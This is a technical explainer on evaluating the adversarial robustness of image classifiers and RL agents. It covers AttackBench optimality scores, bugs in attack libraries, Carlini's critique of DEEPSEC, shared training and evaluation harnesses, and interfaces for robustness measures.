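The best possible curve is unknown, so the benchmark estimates it. For each image it takes the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found. These distances define an imaginary best attack, a\*, and ε₀ is the distance of the image that a\* needs the largest perturbation to fool. The local optimality of attack a on one model is

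ξₐ = (ρ · ε₀ − AURECₐ(ε₀)) / (ρ · ε₀ − AUREC₍ₐ\*₎(ε₀)).

The product ρ · ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. The top of the fraction is therefore the area that attack a removes, and the bottom is the area that the best attack removes. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best distance on every image, and 0 means that it fooled the model on none within ε₀. The *AttackBench* conference paper prints ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ, but a\* reduces accuracy to zero at ε₀, so the formula only works with the clean accuracy, as in the extended version. The global optimality is the plain average over the set M of models:

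ξ̄ₐ = (1/|M|) · Σ ξₐ (summing over the models in M).

A made-up example with five images and two attacks shows the arithmetic. The distances are in units of 1/255.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (misclassified from the start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The clean accuracy is 4/5 = 0.8 and ε₀ is 4, so an attack that never succeeds has an area of 3.2. The best attack's area is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2. Attack A has an area of (0 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2.2, because its distance of 6 counts as 4. Attack B has an area of 2.4. A's optimality is (3.2 − 2.2)/(3.2 − 2) = 83%, and B's is (3.2 − 2.4)/(3.2 − 2) = 67%.

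A comparison at one budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Attack A is stronger over the whole curve, but at ε = 2/255 it leaves 60% of the images correctly classified and B leaves 40%, so B looks stronger.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, points out that optimality also depends on which other attacks are in the pool. Suppose a third attack fools the model on image 5 at a distance of 2. Then ε₀ drops to 3, the best area becomes 1.6, and A and B both score 50%, so A loses its lead even though neither attack has changed. With 10,000 test images, one result rarely matters this much, but a strong new attack can still lower the other attacks' scores. The benchmark stores every attack's distances, so when someone adds an attack, it can recalculate all the scores without running the old attacks again. It identifies each image by a digital fingerprint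 so that everyone's results refer to the same images.

### The same attack in different libraries

The comparison covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, counting a library's version of an attack once for each distance it supports. The distances include ℓ0, the number of values that the attacker changes, and ℓ1, the sum of the sizes of all changes. All 102 implementations ran on the whole CIFAR-10 test set against five models, for a total of 510 runs. A shorter list of 35 implementations ran on 5,000 ImageNet images against four models, for a total of 140 runs.

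The best attacks on CIFAR-10 came close to the estimated optimum. Under ℓ∞, a targeted version of APGD (the PGD variant with automatic step sizes from AutoAttack) reached a global optimality of 97.6%. Under ℓ2, the minimum-norm attack DDN reached 92.9%. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, which is consistent with Croce and Hein's finding that a fixed step size is one reason PGD often fails. No attack reached 100%, so a combination of attacks should still do better than any single one.

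The table shows how much the results of ordinary PGD depend on the library. It gives the local optimality of five versions under ℓ∞ on three of the CIFAR-10 models.

| Library | Certified defense (%) | Training for unseen attacks (%) | k-WTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 |
| ART | 95.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 |
| DeepRobust | 94.7 | 85.4 | 81.7 |
| Foolbox | 93.4 | 96.5 | 76.0 |
| TorchAttacks | 94.5 | 85.1 | 80.9 |

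The versions' scores are almost equal on the first model and differ by up to 12 points on the other two. No library is best on all three models. ART ranks first on the k-WTA model and among the last on the model in the middle column. But the one-step attack FGSM scored the same in CleverHans, ART, DeepRobust, Foolbox and TorchAttacks on each of these models. FGSM has no step count or step schedule to choose, so there is little for the libraries to implement differently.

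The largest gap is for APGD. The next table compares the original code with ART's version on CIFAR-10. The ART score for ℓ2 is the mean over the five models.

| Distance | Original code (%) | ART (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 90.9 | 25.6 |
| ℓ2 | 92.9 | 71.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 97.5 | 77.5 |

*AttackBench* traces the ℓ1 gap to one default setting. ART starts APGD from five random points, while the original code starts from one. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, since each one is another chance to find an adversarial example, but they can make it weaker when the number of passes is limited. If each start runs for 100 steps, five starts use up to 1,000 passes at a value of ε where the attack fails. Two such values use up the whole budget, so the program never tries the smaller ones.

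The limit therefore causes part of the gap. For a researcher who runs ART's APGD once, at ε = 8/255 and with no limit, the extra restarts would only add running time. The benchmark ran each version with its defaults, so its scores cannot separate the effect of the restarts from that of other differences in the code.

The two ℓ1 scores are also for slightly different attacks. The 90.9% is for APGD-ℓ1, a variant designed for this distance, while the ART score is for plain APGD. AdvLib's plain APGD averages about 81% over the five models, so the gap between the two libraries on plain APGD is closer to 55 points than 65. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats the two figures but credits the 90.9% to AdvLib. It advises researchers to check an attack's code before using it.

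A researcher who tests a library only on an undefended model could easily miss such a weakness. In the ℓ2 results, ART's APGD scored 95.8% on the undefended model, close to the original code's 97.9%. On the model with adversarial training and data augmentation, it scored 54.3%, while the original code scored 96.0%.

On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while AdvLib's rewritten version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. The original uses the cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio, which may explain the gap. But the benchmark did not test the losses separately from the rest of the code, and the original did very well on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 result is also uncertain, because the ImageNet ranking lists the two versions together as giving similar results.

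Some attack implementations fail to finish. The original code of the BB attack crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start. TorchAttacks's DeepFool fails on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of the FMN attack crashes while projecting the image back into the allowed range. Some versions of FAB and C&W are inefficient because they compute the gradients of two logits separately. This takes two backward passes per step when one would be enough, so they complete fewer steps within the same budget.

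One result suggests an error in the benchmark as well. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model under ℓ2, TorchAttacks's APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never searched for an adversarial image. Its 5.2% success rate is the model's error rate on clean images. The formula gives such an attack an optimality of zero, but the extended version of *AttackBench* lists 66.2%. Either the program handles failed images differently from the formula or the entry is wrong. This makes optimality scores hard to interpret when the success rate is low.

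On the project's website, Cinà, Rony, Pintor and colleagues warn that faulty attacks may have inflated results in published work. They have released an early test version of the benchmark as a Python package, which runs attacks from several of the libraries through a common interface.

### Attack code that returns the wrong image

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues had already found a serious fault in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The loss doesn't rise at every PGD step, so an image can cross the decision boundary at step 20 and cross back by step 50. The libraries returned the last image instead of the best one found. If the last image did not fool the model, the evaluation counted the original image as robust, even when an earlier step had succeeded. The affected versions, listed in the paper's appendix, were CleverHans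 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6.

AutoAttack has a related fault in that it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless when the evaluation counts successes on the attacked model, but it gives misleading results when a researcher uses the output images to attack a different model.

*AttackBench* avoids this fault because its wrapper keeps the best image the attack finds. A user who calls the library's code directly may therefore get a weaker result than the benchmark's score.

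Pintor and colleagues listed six ways in which gradient-based attacks fail. For each, they defined a remedy and an indicator, which is a check that a program can run automatically.

| Failure | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is unusable | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty layer with a simple stand-in during the backward pass |
| The gradient is mostly noise | The loss differs by more than 10% on average between the image and 100 random points very close to it | Average the loss over many random perturbations |
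| The program returns the wrong image | The last image is not adversarial but an earlier one was | Keep the best image |
| The attack stops too soon | The best loss so far still improved by more than 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defense | The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Build the whole defense into the attack |
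| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

A researcher first tests the gradient on about ten images, since there is no point attacking the full set with a useless gradient. After running the attack, the researcher checks for the next three failures, applies the remedies and repeats the attack on the affected images. The researcher runs the last check, the attack without a limit, only if the repeated attack still fails.

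The thresholds leave some room for error. In the noise check, defenses with noisy gradients scored above 40% and the other models scored about 3% or less, so any threshold from 10% to 30% would have separated them.

Pintor and colleagues then repeated the evaluations of seven published defenses on 100 images each. The table shows robust accuracy under a copy of the original evaluation, under APGD with each of its two losses, and after the repairs.

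| Defense | Original (%) | APGD, cross-entropy (%) | APGD, logits ratio (%) | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-WTA | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble with a diversity penalty | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector of adversarial images | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

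In the original k-WTA evaluation, the program found adversarial versions of 23% of the images but discarded them. The evaluation also had a noisy gradient and used too few steps. Fixing all three problems lowered the accuracy to 9%, about half the accuracy under Croce and Hein's full AutoAttack test.

The two APGD columns show that neither loss is reliable on its own. The logits ratio breaks defensive distillation completely, while cross-entropy finds almost nothing. The reverse is true for the detector. APGD with cross-entropy also did slightly better than the repaired attack against deep neural rejection. As a control, Pintor and colleagues ran PGD on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, which scored 0% and 48%, and no indicator was triggered.

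The indicators also flagged six newer defenses that had no known problems. APGD failed on at least two of ten images for every model, even with no limit on the perturbation. Without a limit, an adversarial image must exist, since the attacker can replace the picture with one of another class. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable. The check shows that the attack can get stuck, but they did not go on to find a lower accuracy for any of the six models, so it is unclear how far off the published scores are. Even when no indicator flags a problem, a stronger attack may still succeed.

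### The same network in different frameworks

A framework is the software in which people build and train networks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment across Different Frameworks and Platforms* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the choice of framework affects robustness. The researchers trained the same four image classifiers, two on handwritten digits and two on CIFAR-10, in TensorFlow, PyTorch, CNTK and MXNet. They used ordinary training with the same learning rate, optimizer, batch size and number of epochs, but each framework produced different weights.

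Guo and colleagues then took 1,000 images that all the models classified correctly and ran three attacks: FGSM, an attack on single pixels, and the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class. They repeated each attack ten times. CNTK models were the most robust for three of the four architectures, and PyTorch and MXNet models tended to be easier to fool.

The evidence for this ranking is thin, partly because of the scoring method. For each attack, the framework with the lowest success rate gets 0, the one with the highest gets 1, and the others fall in between. The scores for the three attacks are then added up, and a lower total means a more robust model. If the lowest and highest success rates for FGSM were 50.0% and 50.5%, those two frameworks would get 0 and 1, the same as if the rates were 50 points apart. The Boundary Attack succeeded on every image for every model, so the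 ranking depends only on the other two attacks, which are weak.

Guo and colleagues trained each model five times and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. They didn't compare the robustness of the five runs, so the difference in robustness between two frameworks may be no larger than the difference between two seeds in the same framework.

A second experiment isolates the framework's effect better, though it measured only clean accuracy. Guo and colleagues used a conversion tool to copy the trained TensorFlow weights into the other three frameworks. Most copies kept their accuracy, but a ResNet-20 fell from 82.66% to 74.35% in CNTK. After the first activation layer, the outputs of the two versions differed only around the seventh digit. By the last layer, the difference was large enough to change the predicted class.

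Later studies do not rank the frameworks consistently. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) found models trained in PyTorch more robust than models trained in Keras, a library that usually runs on TensorFlow. On its robustness indicator, where lower is better, PyTorch models averaged 0.09 and Keras models 0.99. PyTorch had done poorly in 2019, and the order switched back for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text. *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms* (2021) compared the phone versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch and found that the more robust one depended on the model and the attack.

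The 2022 study also converted trained models to ONNX, a common exchange format, and their robustness stayed almost the same. This suggests that the differences between frameworks come mostly from training, which produces different weights in each framework, and much less from running the finished model. But models converted to Apple's CoreML format sometimes gave a different answer than the original for the same adversarial input.

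## How does a shared harness swap one part and keep the rest fixed?

Differences in training settings and in attack code can each move a score by several points. Researchers who compare components therefore keep everything else the same by using a harness, shared code that trains or attacks models in one fixed way. An evaluation harness attacks models that are already trained. A retraining harness first trains all the models with the same recipe, then attacks them.

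### Finished models and retrained models

RobustBench is an evaluation harness that runs AutoAttack on model weights published by many groups, so a difference between two scores cannot come from different attack code or settings. AttackBench instead keeps the trained models fixed and swaps the attacks.

An evaluation harness can show that one trained model withstands a given attack better than another, and it can test large models that few groups have the resources to retrain. However, Pan and Yao point out that the entries on RobustBench differ in architecture, training budget and amount of synthetic training data, so comparing them cannot show which component made the difference.

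*VanillaBench* tries to hold the architecture fixed without retraining any models. It matches each robust model by hand with an ordinary network of the same architecture, and takes that network's clean accuracy from published sources, such as the paper that introduced the architecture. Where nobody has published a figure, it uses the accuracy of a close relative, so a WRN-70-16 gets the accuracy of a WRN-40-8, which has 30 fewer layers and half the width. The ordinary networks also had their own training recipes, so the comparison controls for little besides architecture.

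A retraining harness can do better, and a simple example is the command-line program in the robustness library from Mądry's lab. According to *Training and evaluating networks via command line* in its documentation, the user names a dataset, an architecture and an output folder, and sets a switch to 0 for ordinary training. Two commands that differ only in the architecture use the same defaults for every setting the user leaves out. If one network is more robust, the architecture is the likely reason, as long as the gap is larger than the difference between seeds.

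That result holds only for the recipe in the harness. A component that wins with one weight decay may lose with another, and a retraining harness with a single recipe can't detect this. Retraining also takes a lot of compute. PGD training with ten steps needs about eleven forward and backward passes per batch, compared with one for ordinary training, and each new variant and each extra seed needs a full run.

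### From registry to log

Most harnesses have the same five parts, whatever their authors call them.

- The registry links a short name, such as "relu", to the code for one component. All components of a type have the same interface. An activation function, for example, takes an array of numbers and returns an array of the same shape. The rest of the program asks for a component by name and doesn't depend on what is inside it.
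- The settings come in two layers. A default file holds the complete recipe, and a small override file for each experiment holds only what differs. The program merges the two before it starts. A reader can then see what an experiment changed by opening a file of one or two lines, instead of comparing two long scripts.
- The training loop is a single piece of code that every experiment runs. It draws the batches, generates the adversarial images, updates the weights and applies the stopping rule.
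- The evaluation loop is also shared. It loads the chosen checkpoint, runs the test attack and counts the images that the model still classifies correctly.
- The log stores the merged settings, the seed, the versions of the code and libraries, and the results. Without the versions, nobody can tell later whether two scores came from the same program.

The following pseudocode replaces ReLU with Softplus in a ResNet-18. Softplus is the function (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx)), a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as β grows. The default values come from Pang and colleagues.

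```
# defaults file
arch: resnet18
activation: relu
optimizer: sgd
learning_rate: 0.1
weight_decay: 0.0005
batch_size: 128
epochs: 110
epsilon: 8/255
seeds: [0, 1, 2]

# override file for this experiment
activation: softplus
beta: 10

# program, the same for every experiment
ACTIVATIONS = {"relu": ReLU, "softplus": Softplus}

config = merge(defaults, override)
for seed in config.seeds:
    set_seed(seed)
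    act = ACTIVATIONS[config.activation](config)
    model = build(config.arch, activation=act)
    model = train(model, config)
    score = evaluate(model, config)
    log(config, seed, versions(), score)
```

The override file has two lines because Softplus has a setting that ReLU lacks. The researcher runs the baseline by starting the same program with an empty override file.

### What changes along with the activation function

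On paper, this experiment varies one component. Several other things can change with it, and none of them appears in the override file.

- Initialization. The usual starting weights for ReLU networks compensate for the fact that ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the mean square of ReLU's output is 0.5. For Softplus with β = 1 it is about 0.92, so the same starting weights produce larger signals in the next layer. With β = 10 it is about 0.50, and the problem disappears. Batch normalization corrects much of the difference in a ResNet, but networks without it have no such protection.
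- Weight decay. The default of 5 × 10⁻⁴ is a good value for ReLU networks trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, and it may not be the best value for Softplus. The comparison then measures Softplus with a borrowed setting against ReLU with a tuned one.
- Compute. ReLU needs one comparison per value, while Softplus needs an exponential and a logarithm. Equal numbers of epochs therefore don't mean equal running time, and PGD training multiplies the extra cost by the number of attack steps.
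- Coverage. Some network code calls ReLU directly inside a block instead of using the activation that the program passes in. The swap then misses those blocks, the program runs without an error, and the log still records "softplus". Printing the finished network is a quick way to check.
- Random numbers. The same seed gives both networks the same starting weights and the same order of images, as long as both draw the same quantity of random numbers. A component that draws its own, such as a layer that adds noise, shifts every later draw. Sharing a seed then no longer makes the two runs a matched pair.

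A careful harness can put the initialization rule and the weight decay in the settings file, which at least makes them visible. This doesn't settle whether each component should get its own tuned values, which would make the runs differ in more than the component being swapped.

### Three toolkits

EasyRobust, RoAd-RL and VCR-Bench serve different fields, and each defines "one part" in its own way.

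| | EasyRobust | RoAd-RL | VCR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Image classifiers on ImageNet | Agents for a landing game and a driving simulation | Video classifiers on Kinetics-400 |
| What the user mainly swaps | Training methods and architectures | Attacks and defenses around a trained agent | Finished models, attacks and defenses |
| Where the shared settings are | A base training script | Defaults in each class and options on the command line | Four layers of settings files |
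| How a new part enters | A modified version of the base script | A subclass with one required method | A subclass in the right folder, with a settings file |
| What the attack works on | The complete model | The agent without its defense | The defended model, where possible |

*EasyRobust* (2025) is mainly a retraining harness. It starts every method from one standard set of hyperparameters, which the paper presents as the basis for a clear and fair comparison. Alibaba, which released version 0.2.0 in 2022, explains in the toolkit's documentation that each training method has its own script, derived from a common base script. Comparing the two files shows which settings changed. A researcher adding a method would also start from the base script.

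This is less strict than an override file, because a script can change anything. The documented examples include 180 epochs of training with AugMix, which blends altered copies of each image, and 300 epochs of training for the RVT architecture, so training length differs between methods.

The toolkit also works as an evaluation harness that can test any trained ImageNet model with a few function calls. In the documentation's example, an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 76.1% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. To enter a model on the leaderboard, a user opens a GitHub issue with the weights, a test script and a short record of the architecture, the training framework and any extra data. Alibaba checks the result before listing it.

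Alibaba's documentation also shows how other people's methods perform when a harness re-implements them. It lists nine methods twice, once trained with EasyRobust and once using other weights, mostly the official ones. The table below gives five of them, all on ResNet-50. It reports mean corruption error, which is the error on images damaged by noise, blur, bad weather and similar effects, relative to an older network's error. Lower is better, and no attacker is involved.

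| Method | EasyRobust's version | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 64.14 | 65.27 |
| Training with stylized images | 67.73 | 69.32 |
| PRIME | 57.62 | 57.49 |
| Shape-texture debiased training | 70.98 | 67.55 |
| AdvProp | 77.64 | 70.81 |

EasyRobust's version is better for six of the nine methods and worse for the last three in this table. Of those three, PRIME's difference is negligible, but the other two are large enough to matter. Debiased training beats training with stylized images when both use the other weights, but the order reverses with EasyRobust's versions. AdvProp, which adds adversarial images to the training data, does slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 in the documentation's example, which has an error of 76.7.

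Either the re-implementation of AdvProp is faulty or the shared recipe doesn't suit it. The scores don't show which, because nobody reports a run of EasyRobust's code with the recipe used to train the other weights.

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which action to take. The agent's policy turns each observation, such as the position and speed of a spacecraft, into an action. An attacker alters the observation before the policy receives it, and a defense tries to clean it up in between:

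observation → attack → defense → policy → action

Each stage is a class with one required method:

- A policy has `act(obs)`, which returns an action. Attacks that use gradients also need a loss from the policy.
- An attack has `apply(obs, policy, ctx)`, which returns the altered observation. The context `ctx` holds the perturbation budget, the step number and the seed.
- A defense has `apply(obs, ctx)`, which returns the cleaned observation.
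- A metric has `compute(episodes)`, which turns a set of finished episodes into a score.

To add a part, a user writes a subclass with the required method, and the part then works with all the others. The paper's example of a new defense takes four lines and multiplies every observation by 0.99.

The harness also fixes the randomness of each episode. The seed for episode ℓ in a run with seed s is (s × 10007 + ℓ) mod 2³¹. With 40 episodes per run, run seed 0 gives episode seeds 0 to 39 and run seed 1 gives 10007 to 10046, without overlap. The formula doesn't include the attack or the defense, so every combination gets the same set of episode seeds. Mohan and colleagues used three run seeds for each setting. But they trained only one agent for each pair of environment and learning algorithm, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ.

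A poor shared default affects every experiment that uses it. RoAd-RL's PGD takes ten steps of ε/10 by default, so a value reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps push it in the same direction. The steps in Pang and colleagues' PGD-10 add up to 2.5ε, and FGSM moves the full ε in its single step.

In the landing game, FGSM did more damage than PGD to the agent trained with DQN, a common learning algorithm. Performance fell to 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD, where 1 is performance without an attack. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to push the observation across a sensitive boundary. PGD's short steps are another possible cause, but they are not always a handicap. PGD did much more damage to the agent trained with SAC, another algorithm, leaving its performance at 0.590 compared with 0.967 under FGSM.

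A log also needs version numbers because a package can differ from the paper that describes it. The *RoAd-RL* paper describes seven defenses, including a detector of adversarial observations. The documentation for version 0.0.2 of the package also lists seven, but has a defense based on principal component analysis instead of the detector. The paper clips outliers using median deviations, while the documentation uses standard deviations. A researcher who installs the package and compares new results with the published table may be running different defenses under the same names.

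Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), in *VCR-Bench*, built an evaluation harness for video classifiers, with 30 models, 14 attacks and 10 defenses. Video adds choices that images don't have, such as how many frames the model receives and how far apart they are. Four layers of settings control these choices:

1. Shared defaults define how the benchmark normally behaves.
2. Local settings hold the file paths of one particular computer, so that they stay out of the experiment files.
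3. Component presets describe a single model, attack, defense, dataset or metric.
4. Run presets combine the components into one complete experiment.

To add an attack, a user writes a subclass of `BaseVideoAttack`, puts it in the attacks folder and gives it a preset. The program finds new parts by their folder, so nobody has to edit a central list. Models and defenses work the same way, with their own base classes. Attacks that need preparation, such as a perturbation computed in advance, can use a separate hook. Every run records the model, attack and defense presets, along with the seed, budget and frame sampling method.

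Unlike RoAd-RL, VCR-Bench normally lets the attack query the model with the defense in place. It also has a non-adaptive mode, in which the attack works on the undefended model and the defense is applied only in the final test. Plinskiy and colleagues report results from the normal mode when they can compute or approximate gradients through the defense, and otherwise mark the result as non-adaptive. RoAd-RL gives the attack only the policy, so its scores are for an attacker who doesn't know that a defense exists, unless a user builds the defense into the policy by hand.

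The first results from VCR-Bench show the limits of testing finished models. TAdaFormer, a model that adapts how it combines frames, kept 40.38% robust accuracy, and the next best of the 19 models kept 28.59%. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that how a model combines evidence across frames matters more than its size, clean accuracy or general pretraining. But the models also differ in pretraining and preprocessing, and the benchmark retrained none of them, so the cause of TAdaFormer's lead is uncertain. The lead itself looks real. With only 100 test videos, though, scores near 25% have a sampling error of more than four points, and 17 of the 19 scores lie between 18% and 29%, so most of the ranking below TAdaFormer is uncertain.

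### DEEPSEC

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *DEEPSEC*, had an ambitious plan for a uniform platform. They re-implemented many published attacks and defenses behind one interface, tested them against each other on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and published the results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The code works in four steps:

1. Train ordinary "raw" models and select clean images to attack.
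2. Run every attack on the raw models and save the adversarial images.
3. Use each defense to make a defended version of the model.
4. Test the defended models on the saved images.

The main problem is that DEEPSEC creates its attacks on undefended models and only replays them on defended ones, as Carlini (2019) objects in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*. A real attacker would attack the defended model. In a draft of the critique, Carlini adds that the code had no way to run an attack on a defended model. He compares the design to a computer with a scrambled byte order, on which existing malware would fail without that making the computer secure.

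A harness should keep the attack procedure fixed and generate adversarial images separately for each model. DEEPSEC instead tested every defense on the same images, so it measures how well adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. Carlini accepts the results as evidence on that narrower question.

The attack code was faulty too. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC reported that FGSM fooled the model on 30.4% of the images. Carlini's re-implementation of FGSM reached 66% on the same model. JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, reached 76% in DEEPSEC and 95% with the official code in the CleverHans library. DEEPSEC reported 82.4% for PGD, while earlier work had found 100%.

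In the draft, Carlini checked DEEPSEC's FGSM result with the attack from CleverHans. DEEPSEC used PyTorch and CleverHans supported only TensorFlow, so Carlini copied the trained weights into a TensorFlow model. The two models gave the same answers with the same confidence on every training and test image. The CleverHans attack fooled the copy on 61% of the images, and when Carlini ran the attacked images through the original PyTorch model, the figure was also 61%. The conversion couldn't explain the gap from DEEPSEC's result, so the fault had to lie in DEEPSEC's attack.

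DEEPSEC's results also had no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much noise, two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points to be significantly different at the usual 5% level, so many of the paper's comparisons between attacks mean little. The noise cannot explain the 66%, which is almost five standard deviations above the mean. The noise is also odd because plain FGSM has no random step, so something else in the pipeline must have changed from run to run.

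The main defense fared no better. Ling and colleagues set out to evaluate the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but their version differed from the original in three ways:

- It trained for 20 epochs, where the original needed 83 to converge.
- It mixed clean images into the training loss, while the original trains only on adversarial ones.
- It used a small network, although Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD training needs a large one.

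DEEPSEC then ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above PGD training, which contradicts earlier results. Each of the three differences is a confounder, and Carlini suggests they may explain the false ranking.

Another mistake in DEEPSEC was to test each attack only on the images with which it had already fooled the undefended model, which made a weaker attack look stronger. LLC is a one-step attack that pushes an image towards the class the model finds least likely, and ILLC is its stronger, multi-step version. Against PGD training, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC. But the LLC rate covered only 134 of 1,000 images, while the ILLC rate covered all 1,000, so LLC fooled the defended model on about 52 images and ILLC on 163. DEEPSEC also averaged its results over attacks, although a defense is only as robust as its result against the most effective attack.

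Carlini also raised the objections on the project's GitHub issue tracker, where the repository's owner answered the complaint about replayed attacks by pointing to the group's earlier statements. The DEEPSEC paper does limit its claims to attacks that are "non-adaptive and white-box". This partly answers the complaint, since a non-adaptive attack need not be tailored to the defense. Carlini addresses this wording in the critique, arguing that a white-box attack must still run directly on each defended model, even if the attack is not modified first. Carlini is right about this, because the saved images came from a different model and the attack never had access to the defended model's weights.

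The project's description now includes a note that the group has rebuilt all the code for readability and adaptability, but it gives no corrected results. The *DEEPSEC* page on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 21 May 2019 as the date of the last code change and shows 15 open issues.

### Checking a re-implementation

Carlini examined four attacks and one defense in DEEPSEC and found a significant flaw in each. Correct public versions of all five already existed in CleverHans, but Ling and colleagues had not compared their code with them. Carlini asks researchers who rewrite old methods to compare the new code with existing code, but does not object to the rewriting itself, which can expose errors in the originals.

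The rule for a harness is therefore that every re-implementation must first reproduce a trusted result. Until it does, its scores shouldn't go into a comparison. In practice, this takes a handful of checks:

1. Load the same weights into both programs and confirm that the models give the same answers on every image.
2. Run the new attack and the trusted one on the same images with the same budget, over several seeds. A gap much larger than the spread between seeds points to a fault.
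3. Feed the images from each attack to the other program's model, as Carlini did with FGSM.
4. Measure the perturbations and confirm that they stay within the budget.
5. Increase the budget and confirm that the attack does not become weaker. In one of DEEPSEC's tables, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with 0.2.
6. For a training method, match the published score with the original recipe first, and only then switch to the shared recipe.

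The fourth check catches errors that make a defense look too weak. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes an attack on a defense that combines predictions at several image resolutions. The attack code allowed changes of up to 160/255, which is 20 times the stated budget of 8/255. When the attack was held to that budget, the defense kept some of its robustness. The sixth check would settle the question about AdvProp in EasyRobust. If the toolkit's code reached an error near 70.81 with the recipe used to train the other weights, the shared recipe would have caused the gap.

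A re-implementation that reproduces a published score can also reproduce a bug in the original evaluation. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined Sabre, a defense that a security conference accepted in 2024. Fixing one line of the original evaluation code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Its inventors responded with a new component that the published paper had not described. That version contained a second bug, and changing one more line brought the accuracy below the baseline.

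The PGD attacks in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks all had the same fault of returning the last image instead of the best one, so agreement between libraries does not prove that a result is correct. A harness is safer if it checks a new part against at least two attacks that work differently, such as one that uses gradients and one that uses only the model's outputs.

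## How is a new robustness measure added, and how are scores combined?

Most harnesses let researchers swap architectures, attacks or defenses, but report only robust accuracy at a single ε. The measure can be replaceable too. If every measure follows the same interface, a researcher can add one without changing the training or attack code, and can apply it to every model already in the harness.

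### The interface of a measure

A measure needs the model, the data, the threat model and the query budget as inputs. It should return one record per image and declare whether higher or lower values are better and what access to the model it needs. The example below searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model.

```
class SmallestPerturbation:
    version = "1.0"
    higher_is_better = True
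    access = "gradients"

    def evaluate(self, model, data, threat_model, query_budget):
        records = []
        for image in data:
            r = attack(model, image, threat_model, query_budget)
            records.append({"image": image.id,
                            "status": r.status,
                            "value": r.distance,
                            "queries": r.queries})
        return records

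    def summarise(self, records):
        return median([r["value"] for r in records])
```

The class has two methods because `evaluate` may run for hours, while `summarise` turns the stored records into a score almost instantly. Anyone who prefers another summary can compute it later from the same records.

The status records whether the attack found an adversarial example, failed to find one, or crashed, or whether a proof rules one out. A percentage alone makes a crash, a failed attack and a proof all look like robustness. The number of queries also helps to catch faults, such as the APGD run in AttackBench that made only one forward pass.

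A fixed query budget makes query counts comparable across models. AutoAttack has no such limit, and because it stops working on an image once an attack succeeds, it needs few queries to test weak models. In the experiments of *Adversarial Frontiers*, it used between 183 and 7,566 queries, depending on the model and the distance measure. A small budget can still settle some comparisons, since extra queries cannot raise a model's measured robustness. On CIFAR-10, one model's robustness curve after 4,000 queries lay below another model's curve after 12,000, so testing the first model with 8,000 more queries was unnecessary.

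When a harness ranks models by several measures at once, it matters whether higher or lower scores are better on each. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of architectures and training techniques on ImageNet, reverses its error-type measures so that higher is always better. Declaring the model access each measure needs prevents false perfect scores. If a model returns only its predicted class, a measure that needs gradients should report "not applicable", never 100%.

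The table lists the main families of measures.

| Measure | Value stored per image | Better | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε | Right or wrong after the attack | Higher | Depends on the attack |
| Median smallest perturbation | Distance to the nearest adversarial example found | Higher | Usually gradients |
| Worst case over several attacks | Right only if right after every attack | Higher | Whatever any of the attacks needs |
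| Mean corruption error | Right or wrong for each type and strength of damage | Lower | Predicted class |
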